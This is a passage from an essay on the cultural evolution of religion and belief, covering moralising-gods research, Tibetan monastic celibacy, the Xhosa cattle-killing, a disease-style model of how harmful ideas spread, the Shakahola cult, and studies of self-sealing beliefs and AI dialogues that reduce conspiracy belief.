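When one cup was for the player and the other for a distant stranger of the same religion, people who described their god as watching and punishing had 26% higher odds of giving a coin to the stranger. For someone who would otherwise have given 14 coins, that means fewer than two extra coins. In a second game, where players divided 10 coins, the stranger got up to 1.25 more coins. Belief in a rewarding god had no such effect. For strangers of a different religion, the results varied from place to place.

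These are correlations, and the experimental evidence is weaker. Lang and colleagues reminded some players of their god, for example by having them play in a temple, but this made them no more generous to distant believers than players in the control group. Psychologists had reported earlier that such reminders increase giving, but *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough, 2018) describes the question as unsettled after conflicting reviews and replications.

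It also isn't clear that the god's moral views matter. Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023), in *Gods are watching and so what?*, used data from the same project and found that people who listed more moral offences, such as harming others, among the things that anger their god were not reliably fairer in the games. This is a problem for a theory about moralising gods, although the researchers had deliberately picked gods who cared about how people treat each other, which left less variation to study.

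### Which came first, large societies or moralising gods?

If moralising gods helped societies grow, they should appear before the growth or alongside it. *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2019) tested this with Seshat, a databank on past societies. The study covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years and combined 51 measures, such as population and levels of government, into one score for complexity. In the 12 regions with enough data, complexity had grown more than five times faster before moralising gods appeared than afterwards. The gods usually appeared around the time a society passed a million people. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that such gods didn't produce large societies but may have helped hold empires together.

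Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* that Seshat had no information about moralising gods for 490 of the 801 observations, or 61%. The original analysis counted every one of these as a society without such gods, and the paper reporting it didn't mention this. Only one of the 12 regions had a known absence of moralising gods before their first known presence. Societies without writing leave few traces of what they believed, so counting missing data as absence pushed the gods' estimated arrival towards the date when somebody could write about them. In Hawaii, for example, the analysis dated their arrival to when Europeans landed.

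When Beheim and colleagues left out the missing data, moralising gods became about as likely in much smaller societies. Moving each first appearance back by a century reversed the finding about growth. In six regions, however, the gods had arrived with conquerors or missionaries. Without those regions, complexity grew at similar rates before and after the gods appeared, and the gods came first only if the dates were moved back 300 years.

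Patrick Savage, a member of the original team, had already replied in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* that the critics mishandled gods who arrived by conquest or diffusion from societies that were already complex. But in July 2021 the team retracted its original paper. In the notice, which Retraction Watch (2021) reproduces, they accepted that they should have labelled parts of the data "absent" or "inferred absent" from the start, instead of turning unknowns into zeros during the analysis. They stood by their conclusion. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he had objected less to the conclusion than to the lack of openness about the missing data.

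The team then expanded the databank and changed its statistical methods. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2021) again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralising gods. *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021) added data on warfare, farming and herding, and concluded that warfare, supported by plentiful resources, encouraged both large societies and moralising religion. This would explain why the two occur together even if neither caused the other.

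These later analyses are better than the retracted one, but they come from the same team and still depend on judging what people without writing believed. Bendixen and colleagues point to ethnographic surveys in which even small societies often believe in spirits who punish wrongdoing. If such beliefs were also common in small societies in the distant past, a databank built from written evidence will date them too late.

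Joseph Watts and colleagues (2015) used the family tree of Austronesian languages, instead of ancient texts, to infer the order in which beliefs and political complexity developed in 96 cultures. Belief in supernatural punishment by any kind of spirit or force tended to come before complex politics and seemed to encourage it. Belief in a supreme moral creator came afterwards. This supports a modest version of Norenzayan's theory, in which belief in punishment by ancestors and local spirits helped complex politics develop. The evidence covers only one part of the world and depends on the reconstruction being right.

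### The families of Tibetan monks

Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, suggest that lifelong celibacy can benefit a monk's family. It would otherwise look like a good candidate for a parasite, since it stops those who practise it from having children. They surveyed 530 households of Amdo Tibetans in western China, where parents often sent a son to the monastery when he was between seven and ten. Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks, and fathers of monks had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as other fathers. Monks don't inherit from their parents, so their brothers face less competition for the family's wealth.

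Micheletti and colleagues also modelled who gains. In simplified form, suppose that celibacy costs the monk *c* children and gives his brothers *b* extra children. Parents are equally related to all their sons, so they gain descendants if

b > c

The boy is more closely related to his own children than to his brother's. If young men all leave home and don't compete with each other for wives, celibacy improves his genetic prospects only if

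b > 2c

Parents should therefore favour celibacy more often than their sons do. The model has no mechanism by which celibacy could evolve for the good of the wider community.

von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, object that the brothers' gain may be too small. In a family with two sons, one monk and one brother with 1.75 times the usual number of children still produce fewer grandchildren than two ordinary sons, who produce twice the usual number. They also point out that the comparison of fathers included men with only one son, who rarely sent him to a monastery.

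*Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2023), a reply, restricted the comparison to 236 men with at least two sons. Fathers of monks still had about 1.14 times as many grandchildren as the other fathers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from 14% fewer grandchildren to about 50% more. Micheletti and colleagues argue that a monk's brother need not have twice as many children to make up for the monk, because younger brothers who don't become monks have few children anyway, 0.45 on average compared with 1.08 for firstborns. On those figures, a firstborn would need about 1.4 times as many children, and firstborns with one younger brother had 1.59 times as many if that brother was a monk. But the sample included men born as late as 2000, so some of the younger brothers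 had probably not finished having children.

The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the family loses nearly as many descendants as the monk does, though it doesn't prove that sending a son to the monastery increases the family's descendants. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) compared 352 societies and lends the family explanation some support. Celibacy was more common where people married one spouse at a time and probably also where families passed on land. Monks were more likely where the groom's family paid for a marriage, and nuns where the bride's family did, though many of these estimates are uncertain. If celibacy spread only because people were persuaded to take it up, there would be no obvious reason for it to vary with which family pays for a marriage.

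Even if the family explanation is right, celibacy serves the genetic interests of the parents, who choose it for a young child. We can't tell from the number of grandchildren they have whether the monk is glad of their choice.

### Are religious people better off?

The Global Flourishing Study, led by Tyler VanderWeele and Byron Johnson, follows more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, tracking their happiness, health, meaning, relationships and other parts of life. In the first results, published in 2025, people who often attended religious services reported higher well-being on average than people who never did, but the difference was less than one point on a ten-point scale. People who had attended often as children also tended to do better as adults.

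Happier and healthier people may find it easier to attend religious services. Studies that follow people over time can partly correct for this. Shanshan Li and colleagues (2016) tracked 74,534 American nurses for up to 16 years and adjusted for their earlier health and habits. Those who attended services more than once a week had a 33% lower death rate than those who never attended. Chaeyoon Lim and Robert Putnam (2010) found that American churchgoers were more satisfied with life mainly if they had close friends in the congregation. This suggests that the benefit comes more from company than from doctrine.

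The most direct test of religion's effects comes from the Philippines, where Gharad Bryan, James Choi and Dean Karlan (2021) randomly assigned thousands of very poor households to receive Protestant religious teaching or not. Six months after the teaching ended, those who received it were more religious and had higher incomes than those who had not. They were not significantly more satisfied with life, and they gave themselves a lower economic rank relative to their neighbours than the control group did. Most people in the Philippines are already Christian, so the experiment tested the effect of more religion rather than the effect of having a religion at all.

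Averages for current members also leave out many of the people a religion has harmed most, because they have left. Someone whose family cut them off at twenty may appear in a survey as an unhappy person with no religion, which makes religion look better. Christopher Scheitle and Amy Adamczyk (2010) found that Americans who had left strict groups, such as Jehovah's Witnesses and Mormons, reported worse health than those who stayed, though poor health may have led some of them to leave. Some people who stay don't share the benefits. In a survey of more than 21,000 American students, Megan Lytle and colleagues (2018) found that considering religion important was associated with a lower chance of recent suicidal thoughts among heterosexual students but a higher chance among gay and lesbian students.

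### Different explanations for different parts

The by-product account best explains why gods everywhere have minds much like ours, with memories, wishes and tempers. It explains little about why one country is devout and its neighbour isn't. Adaptation is the best explanation for demanding congregations whose members support each other. The evidence that belief in watchful gods built large societies is much weaker. The most promising explanation for celibacy is that it serves the interests of the monk's parents, which neither the monk nor the congregation necessarily shares.

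The parasite account is most convincing for features that reward people for spreading a belief or punish them for dropping it. A clear example is the St Jude chain letter, which Oliver Goodenough and Dawkins described in 1994. It promised luck to people who copied it and misfortune to those who didn't, but offered no fellowship, moral guidance or help. Shunning former members is harder to classify. It can protect a supportive community from freeloaders, as the adaptation account predicts, but it also keeps people in a religion they would be better off leaving. To separate these effects, researchers would need to follow members from before they decide to leave and compare those who leave with similar members who stay.

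## Do ideas that destroy their followers die with them?

Shunning can keep people in a religion that makes them miserable, and they can still spread it. If the religion kills them, they mostly stop spreading it. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit argues that this limits how much an idea can harm the people it depends on.

Kulveit's example comes from what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse reported a vision and said that the dead would rise and bring better cattle if the Xhosa killed their own and destroyed their grain. Most people obeyed, and about 40,000 starved. Kulveit concludes that the prophecy died with the community it destroyed. Nobody believes it today, but it is much less clear that the belief disappeared because its believers died.

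### The cattle-killing

The historian Jeff Peires argues in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1987) that the movement could not have happened without a cattle disease called lungsickness. It reached the Cape in 1853 on a ship carrying Friesian bulls, and had spread to Xhosaland by 1855. Animals could carry it for months without symptoms, so owners who fenced off their herds and burned the surrounding pasture often lost them anyway. Chief Phatho lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. A man who expected losses like that gave up little by killing his herd. He also had a reason to kill it, because the Xhosa believed that sick cattle could mean the ancestors were punishing wrongdoing, and that the remedy was to give up witchcraft and make sacrifices.

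The same disease spread across Africa but caused nothing similar elsewhere. Peires attributes the difference to what colonial expansion had done to the Xhosa. They had resisted it for nearly eighty years, had just lost another war and were crowded onto poor land. News of the Crimean War gave them hope. In 1855 at least five prophets were saying that the Russians were dead Xhosa warriors who had beaten the British and were coming to free their people. These prophets, too, told people to kill their cattle and stop planting.

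Between April 1856 and May 1857, about 85% of Xhosa men obeyed Nongqawuse. Peires estimates that they slaughtered 400,000 cattle, while the Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) gives 300,000 to 400,000. The dead did not rise on 16 August 1856, the first date set for the resurrection. King Sarhili said this was because people had sold their cattle instead of sacrificing them, and the killing went on. Forty thousand people died, at least as many left home to look for food, and more than 29,000 had registered to work in the Cape Colony by the end of 1857. The colonial government gave nearly all the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers and its own black clients.

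About 15% of the men refused. One was Mjuza, whose support would have helped Nongqawuse a great deal because his father, Nxele, had been a famous prophet. *Materialism and Idealism in the Historiography of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing Movement 1856–7* cites an observation by Peires that in one chiefdom the unbelievers relied on men who had inherited wealth their families built up independently of the chief. These men had more to lose and less need to please the chief.

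People still disagree about the causes. The governor, Sir George Grey, blamed a plot by the chiefs to start a war. Peires wrote in 1987 that most Xhosa blamed a plot by Grey. The sociologist JJ Klaas rejects the colonial version in *Rectifying the ‘false’ colonial narrative of Nongqawuse and the cattle culling* (2025). According to WorldHistory.us, Helen Bradford criticises Peires for making Nongqawuse's uncle Mhlakaza the main actor and neglecting the role of cattle as bridewealth and Nongqawuse's message about sexual wrongdoing. Peires had also identified Mhlakaza as a former servant of an Anglican archdeacon, which helped explain the Christian elements in the prophecy. *Raising the dead* (Davies, 2007) disputes that identification.

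These disputes affect how much blame the prophecy deserves. The believers starved because they had destroyed their food, but they lost their land because a government was waiting to take it.

### What became of the belief

At least as many Xhosa left home in search of food as died, and most of those who left must have come from families that had obeyed the prophecy. Many believers therefore survived but stopped believing. One reader of Kulveit's essay argues that the prophecy died out because it made definite predictions that proved false. Another notes that there are now more than nine million Xhosa, who seem to have "done fine for themselves". "Fine" understates what they lost, but the reader is right that the community survived after the belief disappeared.

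If people dropped the prophecy because they could see it had failed, then their judgement removed it, and the same judgement might also remove ideas that do much less damage. But this works only when failure is visible, as it was when the promised cattle didn't appear.

The prophecy also belonged to a tradition that survived it. Between 1816 and 1819, Nxele promised that the dead would rise with new herds, and told people to kill their red cattle and destroy their corn. Mlanjeni, a prophet of the early 1850s, demanded the yellow and dun-coloured cattle, and Nongqawuse demanded all of them. The demands became more destructive over about forty years, even though each prophet's promises had failed. According to Peires, an apocalyptic tradition outlasted the cattle-killing and remained powerful well into the twentieth century. He quotes a later prophecy that foretells family quarrels and then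 the peaceful reign of a redeemer, with no order to destroy food. The most destructive part of the tradition seems to have died out while the rest survived. That supports a limit on harm, though a weaker one than Kulveit's.

### The trade-off between killing and spreading

Kulveit borrows his reasoning from the study of disease, where a germ that kills too quickly has less time to infect anyone else. Applied to ideas, the standard formula has the same form as the one for home remedies:

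R0 = b ÷ (m + a + g)

R0 is the number of converts an average believer makes while the idea is still rare, and the idea spreads if R0 is above 1. A believer makes *b* converts a year. The denominator adds up the yearly rates at which believers are lost through ordinary death (*m*), death caused by the belief (*a*) and giving up the belief (*g*).

If harm did not increase *b*, the mildest version of an idea would always spread best. But harm can help an idea spread, because a man who slaughters his whole herd is more convincing than one who only recommends it. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* equals the square root of *a*, and that *m* and *g* add up to 0.1, so that people would hold a harmless idea for ten years on average.

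| Yearly death rate from the belief (a) | Converts per year (b) | Average years as a believer | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.025 | 0.16 | 8.0 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 5.0 | 1.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 2.0 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

R0 is highest when *a* equals *m* + *g*, here 0.1. At that point the belief eventually kills half of the people who take it up. The idea can still spread at higher values of *a*, up to about 0.79, where the average believer lasts little more than a year. If people give an idea up more readily, the version that spreads best is deadlier, because killing someone who would soon have left anyway loses fewer converts.

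All of this depends on how *b* grows with *a*, which nobody has measured for ideas. If converts rose in direct proportion to deaths, R0 would never peak, and more harm would always help an idea spread.

The myxoma virus gives some idea of how deadly a parasite can be and still spread. Australia released it in 1950 to control rabbits, and the first strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains soon replaced it, because rabbits that lived longer spread the virus to more rabbits. But when the virologist Frank Fenner tested the strains that had taken over, the most common type still killed between 70% and 95% of infected rabbits.

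### Where ideas differ from germs

A martyr can win converts after death. Nxele drowned while escaping from the prison on Robben Island, and the Xhosa went on expecting his return until the cattle-killing, almost forty years later. To include this, let each death caused by the belief bring in *v* converts:

R0 = (b + a × v) ÷ (m + a + g)

With *b* fixed, extra deaths now help the idea if *v* is greater than *b* ÷ (*m* + *g*), which is the number of people a believer would have converted if the belief were harmless. If a believer makes one convert every five years and would have stayed for ten years, their death prevents two conversions. If the story of that death converts three people, the idea gains. The Christian writer Tertullian boasted around the year 200 that Christians multiplied whenever the Romans mowed them down. But the Romans killed only a small share of Christians, so many people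 were left to hear about each death and retell it. If everyone in a movement dies, only outsiders can tell its story, and they usually tell it as a warning.

The formula also assumes that harm arrives steadily while people are spreading the idea. The Xhosa killed their cattle over thirteen months and starved mostly towards the end, after the prophecy had reached nearly everyone it would reach. Harm that comes that late can't slow the idea's spread and can only discourage the next people who hear something similar.

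Finally, the formula treats all believers alike, but the people who die are often not the ones who recruit, as in the killings in Kenya's Shakahola Forest.

### Shakahola and Jonestown

Paul Mackenzie, a former taxi driver, led an apocalyptic church near the Kenyan coast. He told his followers to starve themselves and their children to reach heaven before the world ended. After the authorities closed his church in 2019, he moved to a forest, where searchers later found 448 bodies. On 6 November 2026 a court sentenced him to 200 years in prison for murdering 190 children and one adult. *Kenyan cult leader sentenced to 200 years in prison* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the judge as saying that Mackenzie had won people's trust through his media presence, and that those who tried to break the fast were beaten and tied up.

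On 27 November another court found Mackenzie guilty of manslaughter over the deaths of 123 adults. It convicted 29 others, including his wife, and acquitted 60. allAfrica's *Kenyan Starvation Cult Leader Convicted Over Further 123 Deaths* (2026) reports that prosecutors plan to appeal against the acquittals, and that one of his lawyers said he would appeal too. Musambi's *Kenya cult leader found guilty of manslaughter of over 100 followers* (2026) reports that a third court convicted Mackenzie of child cruelty and radicalisation that week and is due to sentence him in December.

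The magistrate in the manslaughter case found that Mackenzie had set the order in which people were to die, and children reportedly died first. Children brought in no converts, so their deaths did not slow recruitment, and the man who did much of the recruiting was not starving. Enforcers also kept people from leaving, so the number of deaths is a poor measure of how many still believed at the end.

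The belief seems to have survived both the deaths and the arrests. New Lines Magazine's *In Tragedy's Wake, Kenya Grapples With How To Combat Dangerous Cults* describes a detained follower who died after a ten-day hunger strike in prison. In July 2025 police began finding more bodies at Binzaro, about 30 kilometres from the forest. AFP's *'Morgue is full'* (2025) reports that at least four of the 11 people arrested there had belonged to the Shakahola community and had lost children in it. A lawyer told the agency that the new group had watched the first case and changed how it buried its dead. The Standard's *How sly Kwa Binzaro 'priestess' reenacted Shakahola horror tale* reports that police believe people who fled Shakahola in 2023 had revived the teaching, and that Mackenzie kept in touch with followers by phone from prison. Africanews' *Kenya starvation cult preacher Paul Mackenzie charged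 over 52 more deaths* (2026) reports that he and others pleaded not guilty to charges over at least 52 deaths at Binzaro.

Jonestown is a better example of a destructive idea dying with its followers. In 1978 more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple, an American movement, died in Guyana after their leader Jim Jones ordered them to drink poison. About a third were children, and armed guards surrounded the adults. The Temple's remaining members in California soon disbanded it, and nobody revived its teaching. But Jones had been building the movement for more than twenty years. For most of that time it ran soup kitchens and care homes, which attracted people who would never have joined a suicide pact.

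### The Shakers

The Shakers were celibate, so their history tests whether an idea can last when it stops its followers from having children rather than killing them. The sect came to America in 1774 and had roughly 4,000 members around 1840. It found many converts at religious revivals and also took in orphans, but many of the orphans left when they grew up. Later, factory towns offered young people other ways to earn a living, and orphans increasingly went elsewhere.

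A group that replaces only three in ten of its members each generation would take six generations of thirty years to fall from 4,000 to about three. Even with such poor recruitment, the Shakers have lasted for two and a half centuries. They also seem to have lived fairly comfortably, so we can learn little from their decline about whether the belief served the people who chose it.

### Harm turned outward

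Kulveit accepts that an ideology can be very destructive and still last if it mostly harms outsiders. In the formula, killing outsiders leaves *a* unchanged. But it can reduce *b* by leaving fewer people to convert, and it can provoke enemies who kill the believers.

Hong Xiuquan, the founder of the Taiping movement in China, came to believe he was the younger brother of Jesus. He had a few thousand followers in the late 1840s, captured Nanjing in 1853 and ruled a large territory from there until 1864. The civil war killed at least 20 million people, most of whom had never shared his beliefs. Turning violence on outsiders gave the Taiping an army and a state, but their religion did not survive as an organised faith after government armies destroyed the movement.

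The Ghost Dance had nearly the opposite history. In 1889 Wovoka, a Northern Paiute prophet in Nevada, taught that dancing and living peacefully would bring back the dead. Like Nongqawuse's prophecy, his teaching spread quickly among peoples whom settlers and soldiers had driven from their land, in this case Native Americans. American officials feared an uprising among the Lakota, and in December 1890 soldiers killed at least 150 and perhaps 300 of them at Wounded Knee. But the religion didn't require its followers to do anything ruinous, and it continued quietly in several places. The anthropologist Alice Kehoe found a small Dakota congregation in Saskatchewan still practising a form of it in the 1960s.

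An idea can also harm outsiders who are too weak to strike back. Settlers' belief in their right to Xhosa land did enormous damage to the Xhosa and very little to the settlers, and it lasted far longer than the cattle-killing prophecy. Kulveit compares AI to a new species that ideas might live in, which would let them spread whether or not humans survived. One of his readers objects that most ideas already spread without Xhosa believers and haven't evolved to destroy the Xhosa. Another replies that if ideas can spread without people, the result is indifference to people rather than hostility. But indifference was enough to harm the Xhosa when settlers wanted their land.

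### How much the limit protects people

An idea can do great harm to its followers and still survive, but it dies out if it kills them faster than they or their stories can attract new ones. The belief in witches stayed far below that limit because it killed only a few of its believers.

Selection against deadly ideas can also take a long time. Another reader of Kulveit's essay mentions the Chinese elixirs of immortality, which often contained mercury or arsenic and stayed in use for centuries. Historians blame them for the deaths of several Tang emperors. The poison could take months or years to kill, and an emperor who died of it could not stop his successor from taking elixirs too.

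The ideas that exist today make the danger seem smaller than it is. Suppose that ten new movements begin every year and one of them is deadly. If deadly movements last five years on average and the others last fifty, there will be about five deadly movements and 450 others at any time. Only about one existing movement in 90 will be deadly, compared with one new movement in ten. A person deciding whether to join a new movement faces the one-in-ten risk. The written record also understates the danger, because a belief that wiped out a small band of foragers five thousand years ago would have left no trace that anyone could recognise.

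Nearly all movements disappear, including harmless ones, which can also make this limit on deadly ideas look stronger than it is. Most of the American communes Sosis studied closed within twenty years, and hardly any had killed anyone. Most of the prophecies people believed in 1856 have no followers now, whether or not anyone starved because of them.

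## Why some beliefs survive being proved wrong

The Xhosa gave up Nongqawuse's prophecy when the dead failed to rise. The view that culture serves its carriers depends on people noticing when a belief is failing them and dropping it. A *self-sealing belief* resists such correction because it comes with ways of explaining away the evidence against it, or even of counting that evidence in its favour.

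### The poison oracle

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described the classic case in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), after fieldwork in what is now South Sudan. The Azande blamed witches for most misfortunes and used an oracle called *benge* to identify them. A man fed poison to a chicken and asked the poison to kill the bird if, say, a certain neighbour was bewitching his son. He then gave poison to a second chicken and reversed the request. The verdict was valid only if one bird died and the other lived.

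If the poison kills half the birds at random, half of these double tests will produce a valid verdict by chance. In the other half, the two answers will contradict each other. The Azande could explain this by saying that someone had gathered the wrong creeper or broken a taboo, the poison was old, ghosts were angry, or a witch was interfering. Several of these explanations assume that mystical forces exist, so a failed oracle could give people another reason to believe in witches. The Azande tested batches of poison and threw away any that killed every bird or none, but they never tested whether the oracle itself worked.

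Other contradictions stayed hidden because families kept their inquiries to the oracle private, so nobody could compare the verdicts. When someone died, the family used magic to take revenge on the unknown witch, and later asked the oracle whether the magic had caused a recent death nearby. The dead neighbour's family, meanwhile, regarded their relative as a witch's victim and was seeking revenge too.

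Evans-Pritchard thought the Azande reasoned very well within their beliefs. He used the oracle to run his own household and found it as satisfactory as any other method. It usually did little visible harm, because an accused man only had to blow water over the dead chicken's wing and wish the sick person well. The most serious verdicts, which before colonial rule could lead to a killing, were the hardest to check. Geschiere, who reread Evans-Pritchard's book decades later, finds its picture of witchcraft surprisingly orderly. More recent studies emphasise uncertainty and disorder, and how easily people connect such beliefs with modern changes.

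### Theories that forbid nothing

The philosopher Karl Popper had a similar complaint about some of the theories he met in Vienna around 1919. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. A follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain both men's actions by feelings of inferiority. The first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein, by contrast, had predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, and measurements during an eclipse could have proved him wrong. Popper concluded that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations.

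Scientists also protect their theories from awkward evidence, and sometimes they are right to. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They used that assumption to work out where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They later tried the same explanation for Mercury, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, didn't exist. Defending a theory this way is reasonable if, as in both these cases, the added assumption leads to a new prediction that could turn out to be false.

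*Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman, compares how very different belief systems avoid tests that could prove them wrong. Some defences are arguments that believers add when critics raise problems, while others are part of the belief system itself.

| Defence | Example |
|---|---|
| Vague or shifting predictions | A horoscope promises a challenging week |
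| Hidden causes | An unseen witch spoiled the oracle |
| Explanations of why critics disbelieve | A patient who rejects a psychoanalyst's interpretation is showing "resistance" |
| Evidence only on the believer's terms | A psychic's powers fail when a sceptic is watching |

Claims that shift under questioning can be hard to catch. A healer might say that crystals cure disease, retreat when questioned to saying that they help people relax, and, once the critic has left, go back to saying that they cure disease. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this tactic after the motte-and-bailey castle, whose defenders lived on open land and withdrew to a tower when attacked.

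The third defence can be dangerous for critics, as it was in the witch persecutions, when people who doubted the trials could come under suspicion themselves. Nobody has to design these defences. If belief systems without them collapse sooner, those that remain will tend to have them.

### What a cover-up should cost

Probability theory shows what goes wrong when a believer explains missing evidence by a cover-up. Suppose you think there is a 0.2 chance that officials plotted a crime, and a long investigation then finds no proof. If there was a plot, the chance of finding no proof is 0.3. If there was none, it is 0.95, since misleading "proof" occasionally turns up anyway. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a plot is now

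(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ [(0.2 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.95)] ≈ 0.07

A believer replies that the plotters hid the evidence. If so, the probability that a plot would leave no proof rises from 0.3 to 0.95, the same as if there were no plot, and the investigation leaves the probability of a plot at exactly 0.2.

The mistake is to keep the starting figure of 0.2, which was the chance of any plot. The believer is now defending a narrower claim, that there was a plot with a successful cover-up. If one plot in five would have a cover-up this thorough, the narrower claim starts at 0.04.

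| | Chance before | Chance of no proof | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot with a thorough cover-up | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.046 |
| Plot without one | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.027 |
| No plot | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.927 |

The probabilities of the two kinds of plot still add up to about 0.07, because the original 0.3 already allowed for a cover-up. A plot with a cover-up is now likelier than a plot without one, which may be why the idea feels convincing, but it is barely likelier than it was before the investigation. It also becomes less likely with every extra group that has to keep quiet. If a newspaper, a court and a foreign government would each independently stay silent half the time, its starting probability falls from 0.04 to 0.005.

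Some philosophers, known as particularists, argue that we shouldn't dismiss conspiracy theories for predicting missing evidence, since real conspirators do destroy evidence. In 1973 the director of the CIA, Richard Helms, ordered the destruction of the files on MKUltra, a programme that had given people drugs without their knowledge. Particularists think each theory should be judged on its own evidence, and probability theory partly supports them. If you already had good reason to expect any plot to stay hidden, finding no proof should hardly change your mind. But it can't make the plot more likely either, unless you also accept that finding proof would make it less likely.

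### The flood that never came

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a famous study by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, seemed to show that a belief can grow stronger after being proved wrong. It described a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens guided her handwriting. She wrote that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it came. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

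No saucer came. Early that morning Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, people who had shunned publicity now phoned newspapers and looked for converts. Festinger attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with what one has done. Charles Laughead, a doctor in the group, had lost his university job for promoting the prophecy. Admitting that the prophecy was false would have been painful for him, and it would have been easier to keep believing if other people joined him.

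Much of this account is wrong. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed notes from Festinger's papers to show that the group had been recruiting for months. Laughead had sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, apparently none of them printed it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* did. Three days before the expected flood, Riecken himself wrote of "a great deal of proselytizing".

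The researchers also influenced the events they had come to observe. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favourite son. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and when Riecken asked him for help with his doubts, Laughead answered that he had given up too much to stop believing. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his faith had returned. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the light.

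The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later taught new followers under another name, but in the 24 volumes of her teachings that they compiled, she doesn't defend the prophecy or the message that replaced it.

Kelly treats Martin's statement to the magazine as a recantation, which seems too strong. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted, which sounds more like revising the prediction than admitting error. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, for its article *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. He also doubts that the study's flaws seriously weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance. As with the Xhosa, believers dropped the dated prophecy but kept the broader belief, which no single day could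 refute.

Later research gives little support to the idea that failure makes believers recruit harder. A study of a Pentecostal group that had expected the apocalypse found no such effect, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions hurt recruitment. In a separate review, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that groups most often collapse after a failed prophecy, and that scholars missed this because groups that survive are easier to study. Groups that base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better than those that rely on a leader's visions, perhaps because members can blame the interpretation rather than the source. Some beliefs outlast a failed prediction, but there is no good evidence that the failure makes them stronger.

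### Changing believers' minds

Experiments with AI suggest that believers are easier to correct than these defences imply. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over several rounds, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false.

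In June 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses included 2,044 believers, and belief still fell by about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

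In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why the conversations work by changing one feature at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard, with facts and arguments | 10.9 |
| AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI gives answers about half as long | 13.8 |
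| Participants know it will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Participants think of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so the first five versions may not be exactly equal. But removing the facts clearly mattered. In a second experiment, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something else. The standard conversation also worked on people whose friends and family shared the belief. In the pooled data it worked, though somewhat less well, on people who distrusted AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found an effect even when participants thought they were dealing with a human.

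These results fit Mercier's view that people weigh the arguments they hear. They also suggest a weakness in self-sealing beliefs. A supposed cover-up explains the lack of proof, but it doesn't protect a person's original reasons for suspecting a plot. For example, someone may think that explosives must have brought down the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel can't melt steel. That reason fails once they learn that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, even if they still suspect a cover-up.

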